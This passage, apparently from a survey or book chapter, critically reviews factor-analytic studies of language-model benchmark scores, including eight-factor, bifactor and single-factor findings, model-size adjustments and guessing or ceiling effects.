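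## Eight factors from 44 tasks

Several of the dimensions found in small sets of benchmarks are based on only one or two tests. In *IQ Test for LLMs*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks to cover each ability with more tests. They found eight factors, while Burnell and colleagues found three in the HELM data. A revised version of the paper, *From Benchmarks to Skills*, appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

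Two of the eight factors each have many tasks with high loadings. Several of the others depend on one or two tasks, and the evidence that they represent separate skills is much weaker.

### Models, tasks and prompts

All 60 models are instruction-tuned, and most are open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The sample also includes a few commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Seven models, from the T0, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 families, have an encoder-decoder architecture, in which one network reads the input and another writes the answer. The other 53 use a single network for both, as most current language models do.

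Of the 44 tasks, 25 are multiple choice and 19 require written answers. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, graded the written answers.

Maimon and colleagues used three prompts for each task and averaged the scores, which reduces the influence of any one wording. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the instructions, and the researchers tried them on 50 examples with ten models. They rephrased an instruction until all ten models gave valid answers at least 70% of the time. Of the other models they then tested, they kept only those that gave valid answers at least half of the time. Because up to half of a model's answers could be invalid, some scores may partly reflect whether the model could produce the required format.

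### The eight factors

The researchers extracted the factors with principal axis factoring and applied a varimax rotation. They chose the number of factors with Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold for total variance explained. The table shows the strongest tasks in the first version of the paper.

| Factor | Strongest tasks and loadings | What most of these tasks involve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General language understanding | QQP 0.86, MRPC 0.85, WNLI 0.83, IMDB 0.83, MNLI 0.82 | Classifying short texts, for example as paraphrases of each other |
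| 2. Fine-grained entailment and token bias | QNLI 0.92, RTE 0.89, BBQ 0.73, MMLU 0.64, BLiMP 0.57 | Judging whether one text answers or supports another, plus questions on bias, exam subjects and grammar |
| 3. Document reading, retrieval and summarisation | CoQA 0.88, XSum 0.86, SQuAD 0.85, HotpotQA 0.84 and 0.83 | Answering questions about a passage or summarising it |
| 4. Truthful instruction generation | TruthfulQA 0.77, bAbI 0.58, M3Exam 0.33, BBQ −0.32 | Avoiding false beliefs and following simple stories |
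| 5. Specialised domain knowledge | BoolQ 0.84, MedQA 0.80, OpenBookQA 0.68, LegalBench 0.50, GSM8K 0.46 | Answering questions about Wikipedia passages, medicine, science and law |
| 6. Social and ethical judgement | None above 0.38; BIG-Bench −0.35, DailyMail −0.34 | Unclear |
| 7. Faithful summarisation and quantitative precision | SQuALity 0.78, Math 0.49, QuALITY 0.41, GSM8K 0.39 | Summarising, solving mathematics problems and reading long texts |
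| 8. Graduate-level scientific and legal reasoning | GPQA 0.68, synthetic reasoning 0.42, TriviaQA 0.42, LegalSupport 0.40, ARB −0.33 | Answering difficult science questions and some easier ones |

Factor 1 has nine tasks with loadings of at least 0.78, and factor 3 has eight with at least 0.79. Chance is unlikely to produce groups like these. By contrast, only SQuALity loads above 0.5 on factor 7 and only GPQA on factor 8, so each of these factors largely follows the scores on a single task.

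The social and ethical factor is the weakest. Its highest positive loading is 0.38, so it explains at most 14% (0.38²) of the variance in any task that is supposed to represent it. In a sample of 60 models, even a random variable would typically correlate at about 0.3 with at least one of 44 unrelated tasks, so there is very little evidence for the name "social and ethical judgement".

Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors in a table of this shape. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1. Benchmark scores share much more variance, which pushes most of the later eigenvalues below 1, but an eigenvalue slightly above 1 is still not evidence of a real factor. The 85% threshold doesn't solve this, because an analyst can reach it by adding factors that consist mostly of noise.

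The eight factors together explain at least 62% of the variance in every task. The share is lowest for MMLU, which has a uniqueness of 0.38. Maimon and colleagues take this as a sign that the factors cover the tasks well, but the coverage is partly due to the number of factors. Eight components of a random table of the same size would explain about 45% of the variance.

Near-duplicate tasks can also strengthen a factor. Factor 3 includes two versions of the HotpotQA question set. The tasks also include RTE and GLUE-RTE, which draw on the same series of entailment challenges. Two versions of one test will correlate strongly even if they share no broader skill with other tests.

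### How language models named the factors

To name a factor, Maimon and colleagues selected the tasks whose loadings, ignoring the sign, were at least one standard deviation above that factor's average. They gave two language models these tasks, their loadings and a short description of each task, and asked them to name the skill. They then chose names on which the models agreed and edited them.

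This procedure gives every factor a name, however weak the factor is. The threshold depends on the factor's own loadings, so some tasks will normally pass it even when all the loadings are low. The prompt also described the factors to the language models as skills and gave no option to answer that a group of tasks had nothing in common. A comparison with names for randomly chosen groups of tasks would show how strongly a plausible name indicates a shared skill.

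Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that naming the factors is subjective and that they did not validate the names systematically. Some of the names fit poorly. MMLU consists of exam questions but belongs to the factor for entailment and token bias. ARB (Advanced Reasoning Benchmark) loads negatively on the factor for graduate-level reasoning. BoolQ has the highest loading on specialised knowledge, although its yes-or-no questions come with a Wikipedia passage.

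### Similar tasks that separate and different tasks that join

Maimon and colleagues argue that the factors reflect what tasks demand of a model, not superficial features such as subject or format. In one of their examples, GPQA and TriviaQA both ask factual questions, but the researchers assign GPQA to graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA to document reading. They explain that GPQA requires difficult derivations in physics, while TriviaQA requires a model to find evidence in a text.

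The separation is less clear in the loadings. TriviaQA also loads at 0.42 on the graduate-level factor, which is supposed to distinguish it from GPQA, and no task except GPQA loads higher on that factor.

QNLI and MNLI are a better example of similar tasks that load on different factors. Both test whether a model can tell how two pieces of text relate, and both belong to GLUE, a collection of short language tests, but QNLI loads at 0.92 on factor 2 and MNLI at 0.82 on factor 1. Maimon and colleagues say that QNLI requires finer inference. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the loadings and did not test it on new tasks.

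Other tasks share a factor although they look different. SQuALity involves summarizing long documents and Math involves solving mathematics problems, but both load on factor 7. According to the researchers, this is because a small error can ruin the answer in either task. However, the factor explains much less of the variance in Math (24%) than in SQuALity (61%).

Training could also explain factor 7. The three models that score highest on it are Phi-4, Qwen2.5-7B, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. According to Maimon and colleagues, developers trained all three on synthetic step-by-step solutions to mathematics and logic problems. This training could improve long summaries and mathematical answers in different ways, so the two tasks need not require the same skill.

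Task format has a larger role in the paper's appendix than in its main text. Tasks with fixed options mostly load on factors 1, 2 and 6, and tasks with written answers on factors 3, 4 and 7. Easy tasks, on which most models do well, tend to load on factor 1 regardless of subject.

### Measuring whether two factors agree

To find out whether the eight factors return when the data change, an analyst needs a way to compare loadings. Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings of all tasks on one factor, a, with their loadings on another factor, b:

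φ = Σ a_j b_j / √(Σ a_j² · Σ b_j²)

The sums run over all the tasks j. The coefficient is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated in this sense. Maimon and colleagues treat 0.90 or more as strong similarity.

Principal angles compare whole sets of factors. A factor's loadings define a direction in a space with one axis per task, and eight factors span an eight-dimensional subspace. The smallest principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among the directions perpendicular to those already matched. An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means a direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

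For a single pair of factors, the cosine of the angle between them equals Tucker's coefficient, apart from the sign, so the paper's limit of 25° for strong similarity corresponds to a coefficient of 0.91.

Two factors can easily have high congruence when all their loadings are positive. In the six-task example with reading and arithmetic, the largest component weights all tasks equally, while the reading factor after varimax has loadings of 0.815 on the reading tasks and 0.368 on the arithmetic tasks. Their congruence is 0.94, although the first describes general ability and the second mainly reading.

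### What the robustness tests show

Maimon and colleagues changed the data or the number of factors, repeated the analysis and compared the results with the original solution.

| Change | Angle from the original factors | Equivalent congruence |
|---|---|---|
| One task removed | At most 2.4° | At least 0.999 |
| 30% of models removed at random | Under 14° | Above 0.97 |
| Nine or ten factors | At most 26° | At least 0.90 |
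| Seven factors | Over 60° for the lost factor | Below 0.50 |
| Six factors | At least 43° and 55° for two lost factors | At most 0.73 and 0.57 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly higher limits for three of these tests (2.7°, 17° and 27°), but the conclusions are the same. The strongest tasks and the factor names also stayed consistent in all five random subsets of models.

The researchers rotated each new solution to match the original as closely as possible (Procrustes alignment) before measuring the angles. The small angles are good evidence that the analysis recovers the same eight-dimensional space each time, but weaker evidence that it recovers the same individual factors, because the alignment can undo a rotation that would have changed the factors' meaning.

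Removing models at random is also a mild test. Each subset keeps 42 of the original 60 models, so it shares most of its data with the full sample it is compared with. On average, about five of the seven encoder-decoder models remain in each subset, so if those seven models create a factor, it will usually reappear. Random subsets also cannot show whether the factors would describe a new kind of model.

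In an appendix, Maimon and colleagues ran a harder test on a separate leaderboard for embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers for search and comparison. They split these models into groups of 80% and 20%, estimated six factors in each group and compared the results. Three factors agreed well, but two differed by more than 70°. The smaller group was probably too small to estimate weak factors accurately. Still, the result shows that such factors can look much less stable when the two samples share no models.

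The tests with other numbers of factors don't show that eight is correct. When the analyst extracts seven factors, at least one of the eight has to disappear, because a seven-dimensional space cannot contain eight independent directions. If Maimon and colleagues had started with ten factors, an eight-factor solution would have lost two of them. Extra factors are nearly perpendicular to the original ones even when they describe only noise.

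The researchers checked whether the tasks on each factor measure the same thing by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of tasks and their average correlation. The value was 0.836, above the conventional minimum of 0.80. But five tasks with an average correlation of 0.56, the average across all pairs of tasks in the HELM data, would have an alpha of 0.86. An alpha of 0.836 is therefore not evidence that the tasks on a factor share a specific skill rather than general ability.

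### The models behind the factors

The scores of individual models give another reason to doubt some of the factor names. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on factor 4, truthful instruction generation. The squared standardised scores of all 60 models add up to 59, and Gemini's is about 27, or 46% of the variation. One or two unusual models can make several tasks correlate, as with the reasoning and language modelling factors in the HELM data.

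The paper's outlier test did not flag any model, including Gemini. The test adds up a model's squared distances from the average across 44 dimensions and flags totals above about 72. A model at 5.2 standard deviations in one dimension and at typical values in the other 43 would total about 27 + 43 = 70, just below the cut-off. The test can therefore miss a model that dominates a single factor.

Pythia-Chat-7B, an early open chat model, has one of the two highest scores on the graduate-level reasoning factor, ahead of much larger Gemma and Qwen models. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to scientific papers and advanced science questions in its training data. Alternatively, small models may mostly guess on GPQA's multiple-choice questions, so that the factor reflects differences that have little to do with reasoning.

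The match with training is more convincing for the two broadest factors. Flan-T5-XL and Flan-UL2 do especially well on factor 1, and Maimon and colleagues point to the models' extensive fine-tuning on short classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro leads the T0 models on factor 3, and the researchers say all of these models were trained on HotpotQA, SQuAD and XSum, among other datasets. These three datasets also have some of the highest loadings on the factor, so it could reflect practice on particular datasets as well as a general skill in reading documents. A new analysis without the T0 and Flan models would help separate the two explanations.

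Maimon and colleagues conclude that scores on seven of the eight factors depend more on specialised training than on model size. Only factor 4 correlates noticeably with parameter count, at 0.72. Most of the open models fall within a narrow range of sizes, which makes any effect of size harder to detect, and developers have not disclosed the sizes of most commercial models.

### Factors and principal components

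Maimon and colleagues chose factor analysis over principal component analysis so that variance unique to a single task would not enter the factors. When tasks share most of their variance, as they do here, the two methods usually give similar results after the same rotation.

Factors and components can look more different than they are if they are not rotated the same way. The first version of the paper applies a varimax rotation to its factors but describes components as fixed apart from their sign. In the six-task example, the two unrotated components have congruences of 0.94 and 0.35 with the two varimax factors, although both methods find exactly the same two-dimensional space. Comparing the two eight-dimensional spaces by principal angles would avoid this problem.

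### Agreement with human preferences

On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the votes determine the models' ranking. For the 13 models in both data sets, the average of the eight factor scores has a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, but excludes zero.

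This agreement doesn't show that the factors add information, because a plain average of the 44 task scores would probably agree with the Arena too. Averaging the factors also gives the weak social and ethical factor as much weight as general language understanding.

The factors could still be useful separately, since Arena users may value some skills more than others. The correlations were 0.65 to 0.81 for general understanding, entailment and domain knowledge, about 0.40 for social judgement and long documents, and at most 0.29 for the other three, which include instruction following (factor 4). Instruction following ought to matter to Arena users, because they judge how well a model responds to their own requests. Its weak correlation suggests that factor 4 measures something narrower than its name implies, though 13 models are too few to be sure.

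### Predicting missing scores

Maimon and colleagues also used the factors to predict models' scores on a task they had left out of the analysis. They estimated the task's eight loadings from the scores of 12 varied models, then predicted the scores of the remaining models. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.85 for well-represented tasks such as BoolQ, CoQA and GLUE-RTE. Errors were larger for tasks such as bAbI, which resemble few others in the set.

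These predictions show that the scores contain a lot of redundancy, but they are weaker evidence of how many skills there are, because a single general factor would also predict many of the scores. GLUE-RTE is especially easy to predict because RTE stays in the analysis when GLUE-RTE is left out. Comparing predictions from one, three and eight factors would show how much the smaller factors contribute.

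### From the first version to the revision

The first version presents the method as an IQ test that uncovers core skills. The revised abstract is more cautious. It calls the factors "skill-like" and emphasises that a few of them capture most of the structure in the scores. Both versions report eight factors from the same 60 models and 44 tasks, so the revised result does not count as a replication.

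In the first version, some descriptions of the factors don't match the loadings. The appendix places GSM8K and LegalSupport under general language understanding, but the table of loadings lists GSM8K under factors 5 and 7 and LegalSupport under factor 8. The appendix also gives SQuALity a high loading on factor 4, while the table lists it under factor 7. For factor 7, one passage names Phi-4 as the leading model and another names Command R and BLOOMZ-3B among the top models.

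These mismatches may be mistakes, or they may be left over from an earlier analysis. If they are left over, some of the smaller factors changed more between analyses than the robustness tests suggest. For the broad document-reading factor, the main text and the table agree on SQuAD, XSum and CoQA.

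## Leaderboards on which one factor dominates

Maimon and colleagues described 44 tasks with eight factors, but on public leaderboards, which tend to cover more models and fewer benchmarks, a single factor often explains two thirds or more of the variance. Parallel analysis usually finds no further factors. Other tests of the same scores do find additional structure, but it is small and hard to name.

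### A theory of human abilities applied to 591 models

For the 2024 journal version of *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face. Many were minor variations on the same model, so they removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

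The researchers wanted to know whether the scores fit the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into a general ability and several broad abilities below it. They chose 12 tests and assigned three to each of four broad abilities: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular domains. Nine of the tests consist of MMLU questions, and the other three are GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

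The confirmatory model failed because it gave two of the four abilities a negative residual variance. Residual variance is the variance that general ability leaves unexplained, and it can't be negative, so the solution had no sensible interpretation.

The choice of tests for each ability was probably a large part of the problem. Ilić and Gignac put HellaSwag under fluid reasoning with two mathematics tests, but it correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.58. Its correlation with WinoGrande, a reading test in their scheme, is 0.95. Sorting the other 11 tests by content gives these averages from the published correlations:

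| Pair of tests | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two reading or knowledge tests | 0.94 |
| Two mathematics tests | 0.64 |
| One mathematics test and one reading or knowledge test | 0.66 |

Reading and knowledge tests share something that the mathematics tests lack. The mathematics tests correlate no more with one another than with the other tests, so there is no sign of a separate mathematics factor. Measurement error doesn't explain this, because the two lower average correlations are nearly equal, at 0.75 and 0.74, after correction for the tests' reliability.

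These models were also poor at mathematics. They solved an average of 18% of the GSM8K problems and scored 31 to 43% on the four MMLU mathematics tests, where random guessing would score about 25%. A mathematics factor would be hard to detect in a sample where most models had little mathematical skill.

After the failure, Ilić and Gignac looked for a structure in the data. Parallel analysis supported one factor, but a one-factor model fit badly. Its Tucker-Lewis index, a measure similar to the CFI, was 0.81, below the 0.95 they required. A two-factor model reached 0.87, and its factors correlated at 0.78. That correlation is close to the 0.75 between reading and arithmetic in the six-task example, where Kaiser's rule also kept only one dimension.

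The final model is a bifactor model. All 12 tests load on a general factor, with an average loading of 0.81, and this factor explains 65.6% of the variance. A specific factor for reading, writing and domain knowledge has an average loading of 0.50, so it explains roughly a quarter of the variance in a typical test of that kind.

### What the good fit means

The accepted model reproduces the correlations closely (CFI = 0.984), but it needs the specific factor and three correlated residuals in addition to the general factor. Each correlated residual allows two tests to share variance that no factor explains, so it serves the same purpose as a small specific factor with only two tests. The three pairs are HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two history exams, and two tests of school mathematics.

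Ilić and Gignac added these parts after seeing the data. They chose two of the residual correlations because the tests correlated so strongly, and the third because a statistic showed that it would improve the fit. The high CFI therefore describes how well the model fits the same scores they used to choose these parts. The larger samples are not an independent check either, because the researchers selected both the 591 and the 1,599 language models from the same 2,415.

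The RMSEA was 0.089, slightly above the researchers' limit of 0.08. They accepted this value because another fit index was very good and because the RMSEA is sensitive to residual correlations missing from a model. But if missing correlations explain the high value, more pairs of tests share something that the factors don't account for.

It is also unclear how general the general factor is. The model has no specific factor for mathematics, so the mathematics tests largely define the general one. A composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions has the highest general loading, 0.96. Two broad groups of tests are too few to distinguish general ability from an ability that matters most for mathematics. Ilić and Gignac prefer another explanation, that mathematics requires precision and error correction that help with many tasks. They note that arithmetic is a strong indicator of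 general intelligence in humans too.

They acknowledge that their tests were narrow, which may have inflated the general factor's share of the variance. None of the tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. None covered programming or instruction following either, so the study could not have found the factors that other studies report for those skills.

### One factor in ten newer benchmarks

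The ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* cover a wider range of tasks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh took the scores of 156 models from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. They used principal axis factoring, and parallel analysis again supported one factor. That factor explains 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loads on it above 0.76.

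| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 | 14% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 | 15% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning about long documents | 0.875 | 23% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 24% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 | 26% |
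| Terminal-Bench | Work on a computer's command line | 0.834 | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult exam questions | 0.825 | 32% |
| τ-Bench | Using tools while talking to a user | 0.818 | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 0.768 | 41% |

The last column is 1 minus the squared loading. The analysis reports no index of fit, so it doesn't show whether the programming benchmarks, for example, correlate with each other more strongly than the general factor predicts.

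Haznitrama and colleagues concluded that standard benchmarks mostly measure the same thing. They built NeuroCognition to test more basic abilities with three tasks from human neuropsychology. In Raven's matrices, a model completes an abstract pattern. In the spatial working memory test, it looks for tokens hidden in boxes without reopening any box unnecessarily. In the Wisconsin card test, it works out a sorting rule that changes without warning.

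Ten models took all three tests. Their average scores correlate at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, the ten listed above plus MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.97, but NeuroCognition as a whole seems to track general ability fairly closely.

Raven's matrices with images are an exception, with scores that correlate at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, solved 49% of these puzzles, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. Visual reasoning may therefore be partly separate from the general factor, although ten models are too few to rule out a substantial correlation.

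Haznitrama and colleagues also point to a correlation of 0.87 between these image puzzles and ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, across six models. Without Gemini 3 Pro, which scores highest on both tests, the correlation is about 0.65. The other two NeuroCognition tests correlate at 0.43 and 0.24 with benchmarks chosen to require the same abilities, and neither correlation is statistically significant.

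A set of tasks designed to differ can produce a weaker general factor. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks from human cognitive research. The first component explains only 39% of the variance, and parallel analysis keeps two dimensions, or one when the set is reduced to 12 key measures. Two working memory measures correlate at 0.08 in the models and 0.32 in humans, and low reliability doesn't explain the difference. As with the failed model of four abilities, tasks that correlate in people don't always correlate in language models.

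### Epoch AI's "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's capabilities index reduces 39 benchmarks to one number. Epoch AI reports that most of the benchmarks correlate closely with the index, with a median correlation of 0.90 and a low of 0.46. The first component of the data behind the index captured about half of the variance, and its weights on the 12 main benchmarks are positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30.

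Epoch AI gives no percentage for the second, borderline significant component. The table lists its largest weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
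| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

The component got its name after a colleague of the analyst noticed that it also separated Claude from other models. The five models that score highest on it range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest include both GPT-5 and the much less capable GPT-4o-mini. The component therefore reflects a developer's profile of strengths more than a level of ability.

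Missing scores make the result less certain. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled in each missing score from the five most similar models. Models from one developer often resemble each other, so this could make a developer's profile look more consistent than it is.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons the first component is so large. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may improve many unrelated skills at the same time because customers want all of them. The analyst considers the second component, "Claudiness," slight evidence for the latter explanation, since Claude's strength in agentic coding apparently did not carry over to advanced mathematics.

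A better test would check whether scores still followed general capability on an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. The analyst thinks this would be difficult in practice because outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a given model.

### Analyses of models from 2026

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu analysed an Artificial Analysis snapshot from 6 July 2026. The main analysis uses 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.79, and the first component explains 79.4% of the variance.

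Four of the benchmarks represent paid work or tool use: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench, and two tests of conversational agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Zhu specified in advance that they would count as evidence of a separate economic factor only if, after adjustment for release date, parallel analysis kept a factor on which these four loaded more strongly than on any other factor. The analysis kept only one factor, so the hypothesis failed.

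Parallel analysis had little chance of finding an economic factor in the unadjusted scores. Even if the four economic benchmarks correlated perfectly with one another, the eight others did too, and the two groups correlated at 0.79, the second eigenvalue would be 1.10, below the 1.57 required with 96 configurations. Adjusting for release date lowers the correlations and makes the test somewhat easier to pass, but 96 configurations are still few for finding a modest factor.

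When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench. The estimates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for τ²-Bench is 0.10 to 0.78), and Zhu treats this factor as a hypothesis to test on new data. The factor resembles the agentic end of Epoch AI's second component, so agentic work is a reasonable candidate for a specific factor, although neither analysis establishes one.

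A cluster analysis of nine benchmarks, using scores for 409 configurations, placed τ²-Bench on a branch by itself. This method groups benchmarks by similarity without assuming any factors. The other three economic benchmarks had too few scores to be included, so the result can't show whether the four economic benchmarks belong together.

Prediction gives better evidence of structure beyond the dominant factor. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the remaining 11, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance in the left-out scores and the factors explained 81%, a small but statistically clear improvement. The improvement was similar for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work.

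Some of the improvement may come from flexibility, because three factors allow different weights for each predicted benchmark, while a plain average gives every benchmark the same weight. The advantage reversed with methods based on decision trees, although these predicted less accurately overall. The predictors for one economic benchmark also included the other three, and Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would be a sharper test.

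A much larger table also supports a second factor. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. Two factors explained over 90% of the variance in the parts of the table without gaps, and using two factors also gave the best predictions of hidden scores. The paper's final method had a median error of 4.6 points.

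More than two abilities may still exist. Adding a third factor would require estimating over 200 more values, one for each model and one for each benchmark, from 2,604 scores, so even a real factor could make predictions worse. The scores also come from many sources with different prompts and settings, which adds noise and makes small factors harder to detect.

### What would reveal a specific factor

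The six-task example has three tests of reading and three of arithmetic. Suppose an analyst kept one test of each and added one test for each of eight other abilities, with the same loadings. Every pair of the ten tests would then correlate at 0.6, and one factor would fit perfectly and explain 60% of the variance. Each test would still measure a separate ability that accounts for 20% of its variance, but the analyst could not distinguish that 20% from noise.

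Many leaderboards come close to this situation. Of the ten benchmarks in the NeuroCognition paper, only one is designed mainly to test instruction following, only one to test work with long documents, and only one to test competition mathematics. A separate ability in any of these areas would appear only as variance unique to that benchmark.

A better design would have at least three benchmarks for each suspected ability, with different formats and scoring methods so that a shared format or scoring method doesn't create the factor. Parallel analysis of components would still be a poor choice, because it can miss a second ability as distinct as the one in the six-task example.

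Testing the fit of a one-factor model is much more sensitive than parallel analysis. For the six tasks and 50 unrelated models, the expected chi-square, a measure of misfit, is about 56, well above the 16.9 needed to reject a single factor at the 5% level. In Ilić and Gignac's data, too, parallel analysis suggested one factor, but the one-factor model fit poorly.

The researcher should also measure each benchmark's reliability, for instance by correlating scores on two halves of its questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 41% unique variance in the NeuroCognition analysis. If its reliability among the same models were 0.95, 5 percentage points of that would be noise, and the other 36 would reflect consistent differences between models that the general factor doesn't explain.

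## Model size and the shape of the score scale

A factor can appear in benchmark data without reflecting a distinct ability. Large models beat small ones on almost every task, so a factor on which all tasks load may partly reflect the number of parameters. Scores also stay between chance level and 100%, and these limits can make easy and hard tasks appear to require different abilities. Kearns examined both effects in the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH).

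### How size makes tasks correlate

Suppose two tasks have nothing in common except that larger models do better on both. If each task correlates at 0.7 with the logarithm of model size, the tasks will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Model size would be the general factor in a table of such tasks.

An analyst could give a misleading name to a factor that reflects model size, because some tasks depend on size more than others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variance in factual knowledge but only about 50% of the variance in linguistic competence. If size were the only thing these tests had in common, knowledge tests would load at 0.90 on the common factor and language tests at about 0.71. An analyst who named the factor after its highest loadings would call it knowledge, even though it reflected size.

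A researcher can remove the effect of size by predicting each score from size and keeping the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted score. Correlations between the residuals for different tasks show what those tasks share among models of the same size. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses the same approach to remove the effect of a model's performance on familiar data before comparing its results on unfamiliar test sets.

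Kearns used an S-shaped curve to predict each BBH score from parameter count. The share of variance that size explained ranged from 12% for Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, to 52% for Ruin Names, which asks for a funny misspelling of a film or band name. The table compares the raw scores with the residuals.

| Measure | Raw scores | Size removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
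| Largest eigenvalue | 11.70 | 9.34 |
| Share of the largest component | 62% | 49% |
| Factors under parallel analysis | 5 | 6 |

The sixth factor only just passed the test, so Kearns used five in all later models. A few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same drop. If size explains 30% of the variance in scores on each of two tasks, controlling for size lowers a correlation of 0.64 between them to (0.64 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.49. Size therefore accounts for part of the general factor in these data, but most of it remains, and models with the same number of parameters still differ a lot in overall performance.

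Parameter count is a crude measure of the resources used to build a model. Two models with 7 billion parameters may have trained on very different amounts and kinds of text, and may have come out years apart. Many models on this leaderboard also share a base model and its strengths.

Adjusting for model size can also remove real differences in general ability. Older children do better than younger ones at both vocabulary and arithmetic. Adjusting for age makes it easier to compare children of the same age, but it doesn't show that the older children's greater ability isn't real. Larger language models may likewise do better because they have more general ability. In that case, size is a cause of the ability, not an alternative explanation for the scores.

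The effect of size is also hard to study because developers of commercial models rarely disclose it. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found a correlation of 0.56 between size and average score across 17 models, using estimated sizes for the commercial ones. Among the 14 models with disclosed sizes, none of the correlations between size and answer quality was statistically significant.

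Even a disclosed size can be ambiguous, because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each word. *CogBattery* finds that the stronger of two shared dimensions is closely tied to scale, but it measures scale by counting all of these models' parameters.

Controlling for a general capability index instead of model size removes general ability by design, so it can reveal only more specific links. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compared its own test with other benchmarks in this way. The remaining correlation was 0.07 with Balrog and 0.30 with WeirdML, but 0.74 with METR's time horizons. The METR figure comes from only 24 models and has a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.87. It was also the largest positive value in a comparison with many benchmarks, so it may be too high.

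### How guessing and ceilings create difficulty factors

In another invented example, a sample contains equal numbers of small, medium and large models, and a single ability determines all their scores. Every question has four options, so a model would score 25% by guessing.

| Task | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, score | 62.5% | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| Hard task, score | 25.2% | 28.6% | 62.5% |
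| Easy task, transformed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Hard task, transformed | −6 | −3 | 0 |

Medium and large models both score near 100% on the easy task, so it mainly separates small models from the rest. The hard task mainly separates large models from the rest, because small and medium models both score close to chance. As a result, the two tasks correlate at only 0.63, while two equally difficult tasks would correlate at 1. With several tasks of each kind, an ordinary factor analysis would find an "easy" factor and a "hard" factor, although there is only one ability.

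The last two rows show the scores on a scale without these limits. Each step from small to medium to large now adds 3 on both tasks, so the correlation is 1 and one factor is enough.

Researchers face the same problem with tests taken by people. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) analysed a physics test and found a factor that contained the questions on Newton's third law and two unrelated questions. The analysis could not show whether the questions' overall difficulty explained some of this unexpected structure.

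The distortion is worst for single questions, which a model can only pass or fail. Sha and Zhao generated artificial pass-or-fail data with a known number of abilities. Their index of effective dimensions was too high by a factor of 1.5 to 8, and the errors were largest when there were few abilities. They also converted the six average scores of the Open LLM Leaderboard into passes and failures. For the same models and benchmarks, the index rose from 1.7 to 2.7 with a pass mark of 0.3 and to 3.0 with a pass mark of 0.4.

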